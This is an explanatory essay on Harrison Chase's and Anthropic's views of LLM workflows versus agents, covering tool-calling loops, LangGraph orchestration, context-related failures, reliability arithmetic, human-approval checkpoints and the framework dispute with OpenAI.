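# Harrison Chase on workflows and agents after Anthropic's "Building effective agents"

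## Anthropic's distinction and Chase's earlier view of agents (2024)

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that produces text in response to text. Anyone who builds a product on an LLM has to decide whether a programmer writes the order of the steps into code beforehand or the model picks each step as it goes. In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that calls the first kind of system a workflow and the second an agent. Harrison Chase, who had been writing about the same question for more than a year, adopted the distinction and then argued about how the two kinds of system fit together.

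Chase is the co-founder and chief executive of LangChain, which makes software for building applications on LLMs. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) dated its first code to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Three years later, investors valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goldman (2025) in *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*. LangChain's LangGraph library is an orchestration framework, meaning software in which a developer specifies a system's steps and the transitions between them. The developer describes the system as a graph in which nodes do the work and edges determine which node runs next. An edge may lead back to an earlier node. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* advertises the ability to mix hand-coded and LLM-driven steps in one graph. LangChain sells tools for running and monitoring agents, so Chase has a commercial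 interest in the questions discussed here, and much of his evidence is what he has seen among his own customers.

### Tool calls and the loop

An LLM by itself cannot look up an order or pay a refund. It can only produce a structured request, known as a tool call, for other software to do so. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything; outside code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The simplest agent repeats this exchange in a loop.

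1. The program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model replies with an answer, or with the name of a tool and the inputs for it.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the tool.
4. The program sends the model everything so far, plus the tool's result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without asking for a tool.

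LangChain's documentation page *Workflows and agents* builds this loop with three tools, which add, multiply and divide two numbers. The user types "Add 3 and 4." The model replies with a call to the addition tool and the inputs 3 and 4. Ordinary code computes 7 and appends it to the list of messages. The program then calls the model again. This time the model writes a sentence giving the answer and requests no tool, so the loop ends.

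The programmer wrote the loop and the three tools, but the code doesn't require addition to come first or limit the job to one calculation. If the user had asked for the sum divided by two, the same program could have looped again and called the division tool. In this sense, the model decides the steps. It bases each decision on its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's input, the earlier messages and the tool results.

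### Chase's levels of autonomy

Chase described this loop, and doubted it, a year before Anthropic's guide. In November 2023 OpenAI had just released its Assistants API and customizable "GPTs", both built on the loop. In *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, Chase (2023) called this a bet because by all accounts the design was not yet reliable enough for serious applications. Nearly all the useful "autonomous agents" he saw either gave the model much less freedom or had code fetch the important context in advance, rather than leaving retrieval to the model. He gave two public examples of agents with less freedom. GPT-Researcher generated sub-questions, found links for each, summarized them and combined the summaries into a report, always in that order. Sweep.dev, a coding tool, searched a codebase, made a plan, carried it out and checked the result, planning again if the check failed.

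In June 2024, Chase wrote in LangChain's *What is an agent?* that an agent "uses an LLM to decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run. He immediately admitted that the definition was awkward. It includes a program in which an LLM only picks one of two paths, and hardly anyone would call that an agent. He adopted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion to stop arguing over which systems are true agents and to speak of degrees instead. On this view, a system is more "agentic" the more an LLM decides how it behaves.

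A week later, in *What is a "cognitive architecture"?*, Chase (2024) ordered the degrees into six levels. He borrowed the term "cognitive architecture" from the entrepreneur Flo Crivello and used it to mean the flow of code, prompts and LLM calls between a user's input and the system's response. The table lists the levels, with examples from this post and the two before it.

| Level | What the LLM decides | Example |
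|---|---|---|
| Code | Nothing | A conventional program |
| Single LLM call | The content of one output | A simple chatbot |
| Chain of LLM calls | The content of each output, in an order that code fixes | One call writes a search query, a second writes an answer from the results |
| Router | Which of several paths to take | An LLM sends each input to one of several workflows |
| State machine | Which permitted path to take, repeatedly, in a loop | Sweep.dev |
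| Autonomous agent | Also which steps are available and what the instructions are | Voyager, a research system that built tools, remembered them and used them in later steps |

The important difference is between the chain and the router. Chase pointed out that a developer knows every step in advance up to the chain, but not from the router upward. Adding a loop makes the steps even harder to predict, because a state machine could in theory call the LLM without limit. Predictability, meaning how far one can tell in advance which steps a system will take, therefore decreases at higher levels. It is separate from reliability, which is how often the result is good, and a system can have much of one without much of the other. Chase wrote that no level was strictly better than the others, and that developers should experiment with architectures as freely as they do with prompts.

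Chase's use of "agent" shifted somewhat. His 2023 post put the plain tool-calling loop at the top of his scale. His July 2024 wording reserves the top level for systems that can rewrite their own prompts, tools or code, so a loop with a fixed set of tools, like the arithmetic example, seems to fall short of it. The shift matters when comparing Chase with Anthropic, which uses "agent" to mean the plain loop.

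Chase also drew practical conclusions from the ladder. A more agentic system runs longer, so it needs to survive errors halfway through. Its path is unknown beforehand, so people will want to watch it and correct it while it runs. Randomness accumulates from step to step, so developers should run each test several times and inspect the intermediate steps as well as the final output. These points are sound, but Chase also claimed that an orchestration framework helps more as a system becomes more agentic. That is harder to accept as stated, because the tool-calling loop hands more decisions to the model than a chain does, yet leaves the programmer fewer steps to specify. Chase himself said in an interview that year that fully autonomous systems are "actually quite simple to build". He said his company had built LangGraph and LangSmith, its product for testing, because new tooling was needed.

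In that interview, Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, Chase favored the middle of the ladder for developers, between chains and autonomous agents. LangChain was aiming there because he saw fully autonomous systems "going off the rails a lot". He thought AutoGPT, an open-source agent that had drawn enormous attention in the spring of 2023, failed because it was too general, while businesses wanted something specific done, with rules about how to do it. Results at the time gave some support to his caution. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, mentioned a Princeton coding agent that solved 12.5% of a set of GitHub issues, against 3.8% for a system that only retrieved relevant text. Chase replied that narrower agents were already reliable enough for companies to put into production, though he had no exact figures.

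The other interviewer, Pat Grady, asked whether all this hand-coding was a stopgap. Chase said that if models became very good at planning, the best design might be a bare loop, with every constraint written into the prompt. He did not expect things to go that far, for two reasons. First, if step B must always follow step A, it is more efficient for a programmer to put them in that order than for a model to work it out. Second, models are not deterministic, and a large company will want assurance that a required order is followed every time. He did expect models to absorb generic planning and reflection through training, but not the planning specific to one business, such as the way a particular support team handles a complaint. Building a custom architecture, he said, takes responsibility for planning away from the LLM and gives it to a human.

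### Anthropic's definitions and five patterns

Schluntz and Zhang started from the same confusion over the word "agent" but handled it differently. They used "agentic systems" as the umbrella term and divided these into workflows, "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents, "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both are built from what they called an augmented LLM, a model with access to tools, document retrieval and some form of memory.

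Most of the guide is about workflows, of which it describes five patterns:

- In prompt chaining, each LLM call works on the output of the one before, with optional checks by code in between. One call might write an outline, code checks it against set criteria, and another call writes the document.
- In routing, a first step classifies the input and sends it to a specialized process, as when a customer service system separates refund requests from technical questions.
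- In parallelization, several calls run at once and code combines the results. The calls may do different jobs, with one model answering a user while another screens the message for inappropriate content, or they may repeat the same job, with several prompts each looking for security holes in a piece of code.
- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central LLM breaks a task into parts, hands them to other LLM calls and merges what comes back. It suits changes to software where nobody knows beforehand how many files need editing.
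- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call produces a draft and another criticizes it, in a loop. Literary translation is the example.

An agent, by contrast, starts from a command or a conversation with a user, then plans and works on its own. It checks its progress against what Schluntz and Zhang called "ground truth", such as the result of a tool call or of running code. It may stop to ask a person for judgment, and developers commonly limit the number of rounds. Although agents can handle sophisticated tasks, the guide describes the typical implementation as little more than an LLM using tools in a loop.

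The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog entry of the same title the next day, praised the guide for defining its terms and sticking to them. The boundary between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest, though. An orchestrator that invents the subtasks directs much of the process, yet Anthropic classes it as a workflow. A routing system in which an LLM does the classifying barely meets Chase's definition of an agent, but Anthropic calls it a workflow because code lays out every path the model can choose. Chase required only that the model decide something about the order of steps, whereas Anthropic requires it to decide the order as a whole.

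### When to use which

Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to find the simplest design that works, which might mean building no agentic system at all. For many applications, a single LLM call improved with retrieved documents and worked examples is enough. When more is needed, workflows offer predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down the path in advance, and where the developer can put some trust in the model's decisions. The same preference for simplicity led Schluntz and Zhang to warn about frameworks, a warning Chase later disputed.

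Both kinds of system take more time and money because they make more calls to the model to improve performance. Agents are generally more expensive still, and their errors can compound. The guide gives no figure for this risk, but if each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole run succeeds only about 36% of the time. Real agents do better when the environment reveals their mistakes, which is why the guide emphasizes ground truth. It recommends extensive testing in isolated environments, with guardrails.

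"Building effective agents" also names two fields where agents had shown promise. In customer support, a conversation leads naturally to actions such as refunds, and a company can measure whether the problem was resolved. In programming, an agent can check its code with automated tests, though Schluntz and Zhang still considered human review crucial for checking that a solution fits the larger system. Their evidence was Anthropic's experience with its own agents and with "dozens of teams" among its customers. They did not report comparing workflows and agents on the same task, so their advice has roughly the same standing as Chase's, since both draw on practical experience and come from companies that sell what readers would build with.

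### The distinction in LangGraph's documentation

On 27 January 2025, LangChain (2025) released a video of about half an hour in which it built each of the patterns from Anthropic's guide in LangGraph and explained what a framework adds. Chase himself responded at length in April.

LangChain's documentation also drew on the guide. In September 2025, *Workflows and Agents*, an earlier edition of the page with the arithmetic example, quoted Anthropic's definitions, credited the company, and gave working code for each pattern. In the prompt-chaining example, one LLM call writes a joke, ordinary code checks for a question mark or exclamation mark as a crude sign of a punchline, and the result determines whether two more calls revise the joke. The programmer has defined every path in this workflow. The agent example has a smaller graph, in which one node calls the model, another runs tools, and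 an edge leads back to the model until it makes no more tool calls.

LangChain kept using Chase's ladder after it adopted Anthropic's vocabulary. A LangChain guide to agent designs that was online in August 2025 opened with the division into workflows and agents, then listed designs by how much control they give the LLM. It described the router as an agent architecture with a limited level of control, although Anthropic's guide, which it cited, counts routing as a workflow. LangChain later rewrote the main documentation page in its own words, keeping the same two categories and five patterns but not crediting Anthropic. The company's general introduction, *What is an AI agent?* (Ou, 2026), still uses the older idea. It defines an agent by the LLM's control over the flow of an application and treats that control as a matter of degree.

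## Chase's case that real systems mix workflows and agents (April 2025)

*How to think about agent frameworks* (Chase, 2025), published on 20 April, responded to a guide to building agents that OpenAI had recently released. Chase objected mainly to OpenAI's view of frameworks, but he started with definitions. OpenAI defined agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which Chase thought too vague to be practically useful. He preferred Anthropic's definition because it is more precise and technical, and because Anthropic groups workflows and agents together as agentic systems.

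Chase praised the distinction between workflows and agents but declined to sort systems by it, because nearly all the agentic systems that LangChain saw in production combined the two. He wrote that he hated discussing whether something is an agent, and returned to Andrew Ng's suggestion that systems are "agent-like to different degrees".

A system can be partway between a workflow and an agent on Chase's scale in two ways. A model can choose from a few permitted actions at every step, or a fixed sequence can include one step where the model's actions are unrestricted. Chase's post covers both, but the design he went on to recommend has separate fixed and free parts.

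### The argument from context

Chase did not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that works in a demonstration often fails in business use, and the cause is very frequently wrong or missing context rather than a weak model.
2. In a workflow, the developer decides exactly what information each step receives.
3. The more a model decides, the less predictable the system becomes, and some applications need predictability for the sake of user trust or regulation.
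4. Other tasks are too variable for anyone to script in advance.
5. So most production systems use both workflows and agents.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises would also be true if half of all companies ran pure workflows and the other half ran pure agents. Chase must also assume that a single product usually contains some work that can be scripted and some that can't. He didn't argue for this assumption, although it is plausible for a field like customer support.

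Chase's argument depends mostly on the claim about context. The common faults he lists include short or incomplete instructions, vague user requests, missing tools, poor tool descriptions and badly formatted tool results. A support agent without access to payment records has to guess whether a customer was charged twice, however good its model is.

Chase cited a survey by his company, LangChain's *State of AI Agents* (2024), as evidence that agents are hard to make reliable. More than 1,300 people responded, 60% of them in the technology industry, and they named performance quality as the biggest obstacle to putting more agents into production. At companies with fewer than 100 employees, 45.8% chose quality and 22.4% chose cost, the next most common answer. The survey doesn't show whether context or the model was to blame for poor quality, and Chase relied on "our experience" for that point.

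LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025), published two months before Chase's post, provides more direct evidence. LangChain tested a plain tool-calling loop as an email assistant on 30 calendar tasks and 30 customer-support tasks, running each task three times with each of five models. It then added instructions and tools for unrelated jobs, such as human resources and legal compliance, and measured how often the agent still handled the original tasks correctly.

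With only the support material in their context, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini passed 83% of the support runs, and OpenAI's o1 passed 77%. All three did worse as the unrelated material grew, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined the least. On calendar tasks, o1 stayed fairly close to its initial 71%, while GPT-4o fell to 2% once the agent had seven areas of responsibility. Performance initially fell faster on support tasks that required three or more tool calls than on shorter ones. Agents with more to track were more likely to forget narrow rules, such as one against taking a certain action for customers in the EU.

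This only partly supports Chase. LangChain overloaded its agents with irrelevant context, whereas most of the faults on Chase's list involve missing or poor context. The choice of model also mattered. With the same instructions and tools, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B passed 21% of the support runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 83%. LangChain thought a custom workflow for each area would probably have done better, but it did not test one.

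Other organizations have since found that context matters. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark that enlarges an agent's environment while keeping the task the same, found that performance generally fell as the environment grew and that better context management could raise it substantially. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* describes tools that returned more than 128,000 tokens (word fragments) in one response, too much for GPT-4o to take in. When LangChain repeated its survey in late 2025, about a third of the 1,340 respondents still named quality as their main obstacle. Many respondents at the largest companies wrote that they had trouble managing context, according to LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*. It is therefore well established that bad context makes agents fail, but the claim that it does so more often than weak models do still rests on Chase's judgment from his own customers.

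### One refund request, three designs

Anthropic used customer service as an example for both workflows and agents, and both can be right. For example, a customer might write to an online shop to say that her lamp arrived broken and the shop charged her card twice.

In a workflow, one LLM call classifies the message as a refund request. Code then finds the latest order, checks that it is less than 30 days old and refunds the price of one lamp. Another LLM call writes the reply. Each call receives only what it needs, and no refund goes out without the date check. But nobody wrote a step for duplicate charges, so the customer doesn't get the second payment back.

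An agent would receive the message, the full refund policy, and tools for looking up orders and payments, issuing refunds and sending email. It could notice the two charges and refund both. It could also misread the policy or refund a charge that the bank had already reversed. The developer would find out which path it took only afterward.

A mixed system might begin with code that identifies the customer and loads her order, her payments and the relevant part of the policy. An agent that can read records but cannot move money then investigates and proposes a refund. Code compares the proposal with the payments on file, sends unusual cases to an employee and issues the refund. A final LLM call writes the reply. The model chooses its own steps in the investigation, where tickets differ most, while code controls the payment. In the 2024 survey, LangChain found that most teams already either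 limited agents to reading data or required human approval for significant actions such as writing and deleting.

Chase suggested building such mixtures by replacing the LLM calls in the workflow diagrams of Anthropic's guide with agents. In the routing diagram, a classifier would send the ticket to a refund agent or a technical agent, each with its own instructions and tools. In the evaluator-optimizer diagram, the critic could look up the order before judging the draft. Code still determines which agent runs when, but each agent decides how to do its part. Chase wrote that this blend "often gives the best reliability", but he gave no measurements. LangChain's benchmark suggests a possible reason, which is that an agent with a narrow job, such as refunds, doesn't need instructions for human resources.

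Chase's argument is consistent with Anthropic's guide, which says developers can "shape and combine" its patterns, and he quoted that passage in support. Anthropic also built a system close to the mix Chase described. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the company's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and delegates parts of it to subagents that run in parallel. Anthropic calls the design orchestrator-worker, but the workers are tool-using agents that evaluate what they find and rewrite their own queries.

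Dividing the work among agents can also make the context worse, because one agent may not pass on something that another needs. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), a consultancy's notes from LangChain's conference, reports that the software company Rippling started with a hierarchy of agents and replaced it with a single agent because the hierarchy had trouble sharing context. So the concern about context that Chase cited in favor of structure can sometimes be a reason for less structure.

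### Predictable systems can be unreliable

Chase wrote that reliability "does not track 100% with predictability", but that in practice the two can be closely related. The refund workflow above is predictable but wrong, since it makes the same error every time and shortchanges every customer who reports a double charge. A coding agent, on the other hand, might edit files in a different order on every run and still produce a program that passes its tests.

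LangChain's benchmark partly merged the two properties. To pass, a run needed a satisfactory final email and the expected sequence of tool calls, with "nothing more, and nothing less". An agent that made one harmless extra lookup and then solved the customer's problem would have failed. This standard makes sense for a company that wants to control what its software does, but the pass rate probably understates how often the agents gave customers what they needed.

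The two tend to go together because a developer can test a known path and check what each step receives. A fixed path also leaves the model fewer decisions to get wrong. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent and unrepaired, as in the earlier twenty-step example, an agent that makes ten decisions gets them all right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A mixed system that leaves three decisions to the model and handles the rest with code that always works succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95³).

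Real systems depart from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the success rate. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, lists error recovery among the things that make agents powerful. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 97.5%, and ten steps succeed about 78% of the time. Errors also aren't independent. When a few difficult tickets cause most of them, more of the other runs are flawless. In the extreme case, where every error occurs in the same 5% of tickets, the agent handles 95% correctly. But the success rate per step may also fall as old tool results fill the context, and then 60% is too optimistic.

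The calculation also leaves out tickets that don't fit the fixed steps. If the mixture can handle only 70% of what customers send, its overall success rate is 0.70 × 0.86, or about 60%, and it no longer has an advantage over the agent. Whether adding structure makes a system more reliable therefore depends on how well the developer has anticipated what the system will be asked to do.

### Cases on the border

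Anthropic classifies routing and orchestrator-workers as workflows, even though a model picks the path or the subtasks. This is defensible because the model cannot change the overall procedure. An orchestrator can create any subtasks, but the programmer has already decided that it will plan, hand the subtasks to workers and merge the results, in that order.

Later writers have drawn the line elsewhere. Weber describes a test, used by some authors, of whether an LLM determines how many LLM calls the system makes. Routing fails this test because one call chooses a worker and another does the job. Orchestrator-workers passes, so it belongs with the autonomous systems. Evaluator-optimizer also seems to pass whenever the critic decides when to stop. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reads Anthropic's guide similarly. It assigns chaining, routing and parallel calls to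 tasks whose parts the developer knows beforehand, and groups the orchestrator with the agent for tasks whose shape depends on intermediate findings.

Chase's claim that "nearly all" agentic systems in production mix workflows and agents depends on where one draws the line between the two. Weber also tallied the designs in LangChain's published case studies of multi-agent systems and found that orchestrator-worker and router-worker were the most common. Anthropic classes both as workflows, while Chase's broader 2024 definition makes them at least slightly agentic. The same systems could therefore count as workflows, agents or mixtures, depending on the definition. This is a good reason to prefer Chase's question of how agentic a system is, but it also makes "nearly all" hard to check.

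### What deployed systems look like

Chase gave no count for his claim, which he worded as "nearly all" in one place and "most" in others. Four months earlier, his company, LangChain, had published some usage data in its *State of AI 2024 Report* (2024). The average run recorded in LangSmith had 7.7 steps but only 1.4 LLM calls, and 21.9% of runs involved a tool call. Even the simplest tool-calling loop needs two LLM calls whenever it uses a tool, so the averages suggest that most runs were ordinary code around one model call. However, the data covers individual runs, not production systems.

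LangChain's users may also be unusual. In the same data, 43% of the organizations on LangSmith were sending records from LangGraph. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, found that only about 18% of organizations used any agent framework at the start of 2026. People who choose LangGraph, a tool for mixing fixed and model-driven steps, are likely to build systems that mix them.

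The best independent evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the teams used workflows in which developers had defined the sequence of tasks. One system, which prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval, combines workflows and agents almost exactly as Chase describes. It always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but an agent completes each task autonomously. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with automated checks. In the survey, 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five.

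Of the 20 teams, 17 had built their systems without an outside framework such as LangGraph, so the pattern is not just a product of LangChain's customer base. The sample has its own bias, however, because Pan and colleagues began with teams in their professional network, most of them in the Americas, and looked for people who were building agents. A company that had put a single LLM call inside an ordinary program would have had little reason to take part.

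Such companies appear to be common. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies on behalf of Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. They classed only 16% of enterprise deployments and 27% of startup deployments as true agents, in which an LLM plans, acts, observes the result and adapts. Most of the rest were fixed sequences or routing around a single model call. If that is right, the usual business system at the end of 2025 was a workflow with no agent in it, and Chase's claim is too strong for business software in general.

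Public examples of workflows are more mixed. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analyzed 6,003 templates that use LLMs on n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting boxes on a screen. Only 23% were straight chains, and many of the others had branches or loops. Some contained a single model call between two pieces of ordinary logic, while others gave an agent tools and memory. Templates on a workflow platform will tend to look like workflows, and nobody knows how many of them run in real businesses. The study is better evidence about the quality of the fixed parts. Tang and colleagues could trace error handling to a model's output in only 684 of the templates, so the code around a model often did little to catch its mistakes.

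*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 practitioner conference talks from September 2024 to September 2025, using language models to help analyze the transcripts. In those talks, systems that automated a process end to end often used tightly controlled workflows, while interactive assistants gave the model more freedom. This fits Chase's view that the right amount of autonomy depends on the application.

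These studies describe what developers build, which is weaker evidence about what works best. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had restricted their agents' autonomy to make the agents more reliable, and their systems had at least reached pilot use. But only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their system with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work by hand.

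## Chase's case for frameworks that support both, and the dispute with OpenAI (April 2025)

Developers can mix fixed and model-driven steps without a framework. In "Building effective agents", Anthropic reported that the most successful systems it had seen did not use complex frameworks. Schluntz and Zhang granted that frameworks make it easy to start, because they handle routine jobs such as calling a model, defining tools and chaining calls together. But they warned that the extra layers of code can hide the prompts and responses, which makes faults harder to find, and can tempt developers to add unnecessary complexity. They advised developers to start by calling the model directly, since many patterns take only a few lines of code. They also advised those who do use a framework to understand the code underneath, because wrong assumptions about it were a common source of error among Anthropic's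 customers.

Chase quoted this last piece of advice with approval and offered his own first product as an example of the problem. LangChain's original agent component took a model, a prompt and some tools, and ran everything else itself. He wrote that such abstractions "got in the way". In his October 2025 retrospective, Chase dated complaints about LangChain to the summer of 2023. Users objected to hidden prompts, bloated packages and updates that broke their programs, all of which the company could fix. They also wanted more control, which was harder to provide because the interfaces that made LangChain quick to learn also obstructed people who tried to customize it. The company responded in early 2024 by launching LangGraph, which Chase described as having "no hidden prompts, no hidden context engineering".

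### Abstractions, orchestration, floors and ceilings

Chase thought people used "agent framework" for two things. One is an orchestration framework like LangGraph, where the developer lays out the steps. The other is an agent abstraction, a ready-made component that takes a model, instructions and tools and runs the tool-calling loop internally. An agent abstraction usually starts with those three settings and gains more as users ask for exceptions to its default behavior. A developer who needs something that no setting covers has to edit the component's source code.

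Chase objected to agent abstractions because he thought agents fail mostly because of bad context. If an abstraction assembles the context itself, the developer has trouble seeing or changing what the model receives. He doubted that agent abstractions were good enough to build reliable agents "yet (and maybe ever)". He still thought they were useful for beginners, and LangChain supplies some that run on top of LangGraph. He compared them to Keras, a simple interface for building neural networks, and thought they should be built on lower-level software that developers can use when the abstractions are no longer enough.

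He described the trade-off in terms of floors and ceilings. A framework's floor is how much someone has to know before building anything with it, and its ceiling is how much they can eventually build. Chase said workflow frameworks have a high floor and a high ceiling, because the developer has to write much of the agent logic but can do a great deal with it, while agent frameworks have a low floor and a low ceiling. LangGraph is meant to combine a low floor with a high ceiling by offering both ready-made agents and lower-level parts. Its floor seems to have been higher than intended, since Chase acknowledged six months later that LangGraph "did have a higher learning curve" than the company's original package.

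### Turning a workflow into an agent

A LangGraph program has a state, which is a shared record of the data so far. Nodes are ordinary functions that read the state and return changes to it. An edge either always leads to the same node or is conditional, in which case a short function examines the state and picks the next node. The refund system from the earlier example could take any of these forms, leaving out the paths for rejected requests:

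```
Fixed sequence
  start → classify → find order → check date → refund → reply → end

Tool-calling loop
  start → model ⇄ tools
          model → end

Mixture
  start → load records → [model ⇄ tools] → check proposal → refund → reply → end
```

In the loop, the edge that leaves the model node is conditional. The mixture uses the same loop where a workflow would have a single node, and sends its result to code that checks the proposed refund. If the investigation turns out to need the same three lookups every time, the developer can also replace the loop with three fixed nodes and keep the rest of the graph. Chase wanted a framework to let a team add or remove structure in this way as it learns what its application needs.

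Replacing a fixed step with an agent takes more than changing the connections between steps, though. In LangChain's examples, the state of the fixed joke-writing chain has one field for the topic and one for each draft, and each prompt includes only the field it needs. The arithmetic agent's state is a growing list of messages, and the model receives the whole list at every turn. A developer making this change must decide what goes into the list and how to extract a usable result, then write new instructions and tests.

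### OpenAI's objection to graphs

In a box in *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI wrote that some frameworks are declarative, requiring developers to define every branch, loop and condition in advance as a graph. The box doesn't name LangGraph. OpenAI granted that graphs have "visual clarity" but argued that they become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and complex, and that they often require developers to learn a specialized language. It presented its own Agents SDK, a library for building agents, as a more flexible, "code-first" alternative that lets developers write the logic in familiar programming constructs without laying out the whole graph first.

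The rest of the guide is less partisan. OpenAI told readers they could build the same designs with another library or from scratch, and that a deterministic program might be enough. It also noted that a graph can represent a system of several agents.

Chase wrote that the passage initially angered him. He replied that it runs together three questions with separate answers:

- Is the framework declarative or imperative? In a declarative program, the developer describes a structure and leaves the software to run it. In an imperative program, the developer writes instructions in order. LangGraph is partly both, because the graph is declarative but the nodes and edges contain ordinary code. It also has an interface that doesn't use a graph.
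- Is it an orchestration framework or an agent abstraction? Chase put the Agents SDK in the second group, so he considered it neither declarative nor imperative.
- Is the system a workflow or an agent? A developer can build either kind in either style.

According to Chase, OpenAI's complaint about dynamic tasks is really about workflows. The tool-calling loop supports his view. Its graph has two nodes no matter how many tools the model has or how often it uses them, so it doesn't get more cumbersome as the task gets less predictable.

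OpenAI has a better case for designs between a fixed sequence and a bare loop. In one example from LangChain's documentation, an LLM plans a report and a separate worker writes each section, so the number of workers depends on the plan. The graph version needs a special command to create the workers, a separate state for each one and a shared field to collect their output. The version without a graph loops over the sections in one line of fairly ordinary Python. The graph does require developers to learn specialized constructs here, although LangGraph offers both versions.

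Chase also undersold the Agents SDK when he questioned whether it is code-first. In the SDK's documentation, OpenAI tells developers to use Python's own features to chain agents together. The SDK provides the agent loop, and a developer can write Python that runs a classifying agent, tests its answer with an "if" statement and then runs a refund agent. Chase recommends this sort of mixture.

This also weakens Chase's claim that the Agents SDK allows only 10% of what LangGraph does. He gave no list of tasks or method of counting. He published a spreadsheet comparing the features of a dozen frameworks, which he said he had tried to make impartial, but he didn't derive the figure from it. A Python programmer can write any sequence of steps around either library, so the figure could only refer to built-in features.

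OpenAI later offered a graph-based product of its own, Agent Builder, in which users assembled workflows from nodes and connections. OpenAI's *Node reference* has since announced that the company will shut Agent Builder down on 30 November 2026.

### Saved state and human approval

Flexibility alone doesn't justify a framework, because plain code is flexible too. A programmer can write a sequence, a loop or a mixture of the two without any library. Chase's answer was that a good framework also provides services that workflows and agents both need:

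- memory within a conversation, and across conversations
- human approval or correction of a step while the system is running
- inspection of the steps afterward, with the option to go back to an earlier one, change something and run it again
- streaming, which shows users partial results and progress during a long task
- fault tolerance, so that a crash doesn't force the system to start over
- debugging tools that show the exact input and output of each step

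Several of these depend on saved state. LangChain's documentation explains that LangGraph can save a snapshot of the state after each step, under an identifier for the conversation or job. A graph with two nodes in a row produces four snapshots: one before the input arrives, one with the input, and one after each node. The program remembers a conversation by loading the latest snapshot when the next message comes in, and it recovers from a crash by restarting from the last step that succeeded. This works the same way whether code or a model chose the step.

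Human approval shows what this involves. Suppose the support agent proposes to refund both charges for the broken lamp, and company policy requires an employee to agree. LangChain describes a function called "interrupt" that would handle the request as follows:

1. The approval node calls the function and passes it the proposed refund.
2. LangGraph saves the state, ideally to a database, and suspends the run.
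3. The application shows the proposal to an employee, who may answer in a minute or next week.
4. The application restarts the graph with the same identifier and the employee's answer.
5. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs the approval node again. This time the function returns the employee's answer instead of pausing.
6. The program issues the refund or declines it, depending on the answer.

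The node restarts from its first line, not from the point where it paused. If the developer had put the payment before the request for approval, the customer would receive the money twice. LangChain therefore advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, or to make them safe to repeat. It also recommends rechecking outside facts after a long wait, because in the lamp example the bank might have reversed the second charge by then.

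Going back to an earlier snapshot poses a similar problem. LangGraph reruns all the later steps, including calls to models and outside services, so the results may differ and real actions may happen again. Recovery from crashes depends on the settings, because in the fastest mode LangGraph saves nothing until the run ends or pauses. The framework spares developers a good deal of programming, but they need to know these details to use it safely, as Anthropic's warning would suggest.

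### Whether a developer needs a framework

Chase conceded that developers may not need a framework if their application doesn't need all these services or they want to build them themselves. He thought memory within a conversation was not terribly complicated to write, but that tools for inspecting and rerunning an agent's steps, and for debugging LLM applications, were harder.

*What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025) provides independent evidence that developers struggle with the problems on his list. It analyzed questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and failure reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, and sorted the difficulties into five families, including agent memory, control over execution, and reliability while a system is running. Another family covers platforms and dependencies (other software that a program relies on). The failure reports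 came from projects associated with popular agent frameworks, so frameworks may cause some of these difficulties as well as solve others.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) compared about ten frameworks and found LangChain and Microsoft's AutoGen the most complex to maintain. It also found that LangGraph's close ties to LangChain limit independent control, although Chase promotes LangGraph for the control it gives developers.

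Pan and colleagues found 17 teams building without an outside framework, for three main reasons. Some needed to connect their agents to proprietary systems that rigid frameworks could not accommodate, some found the basic loop easy to write, and some worked at companies whose security policies prohibited certain outside libraries. Two teams had started with frameworks such as CrewAI and replaced them for production. Frameworks were more common in the wider survey, where 61% of respondents used one and 25% used LangChain or LangGraph. Chase recommends his framework partly for its flexibility, which the teams building without one gave as a reason to avoid frameworks.

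Developers can also get these services elsewhere. Chase mentioned Temporal, a general tool for keeping programs running through failures, as a traditional source of fault tolerance. Temporal's *Multi-Agent Orchestration* shows how to combine the tool with Google's agent framework so that all model calls, and all tool calls that reach outside systems, are durable.

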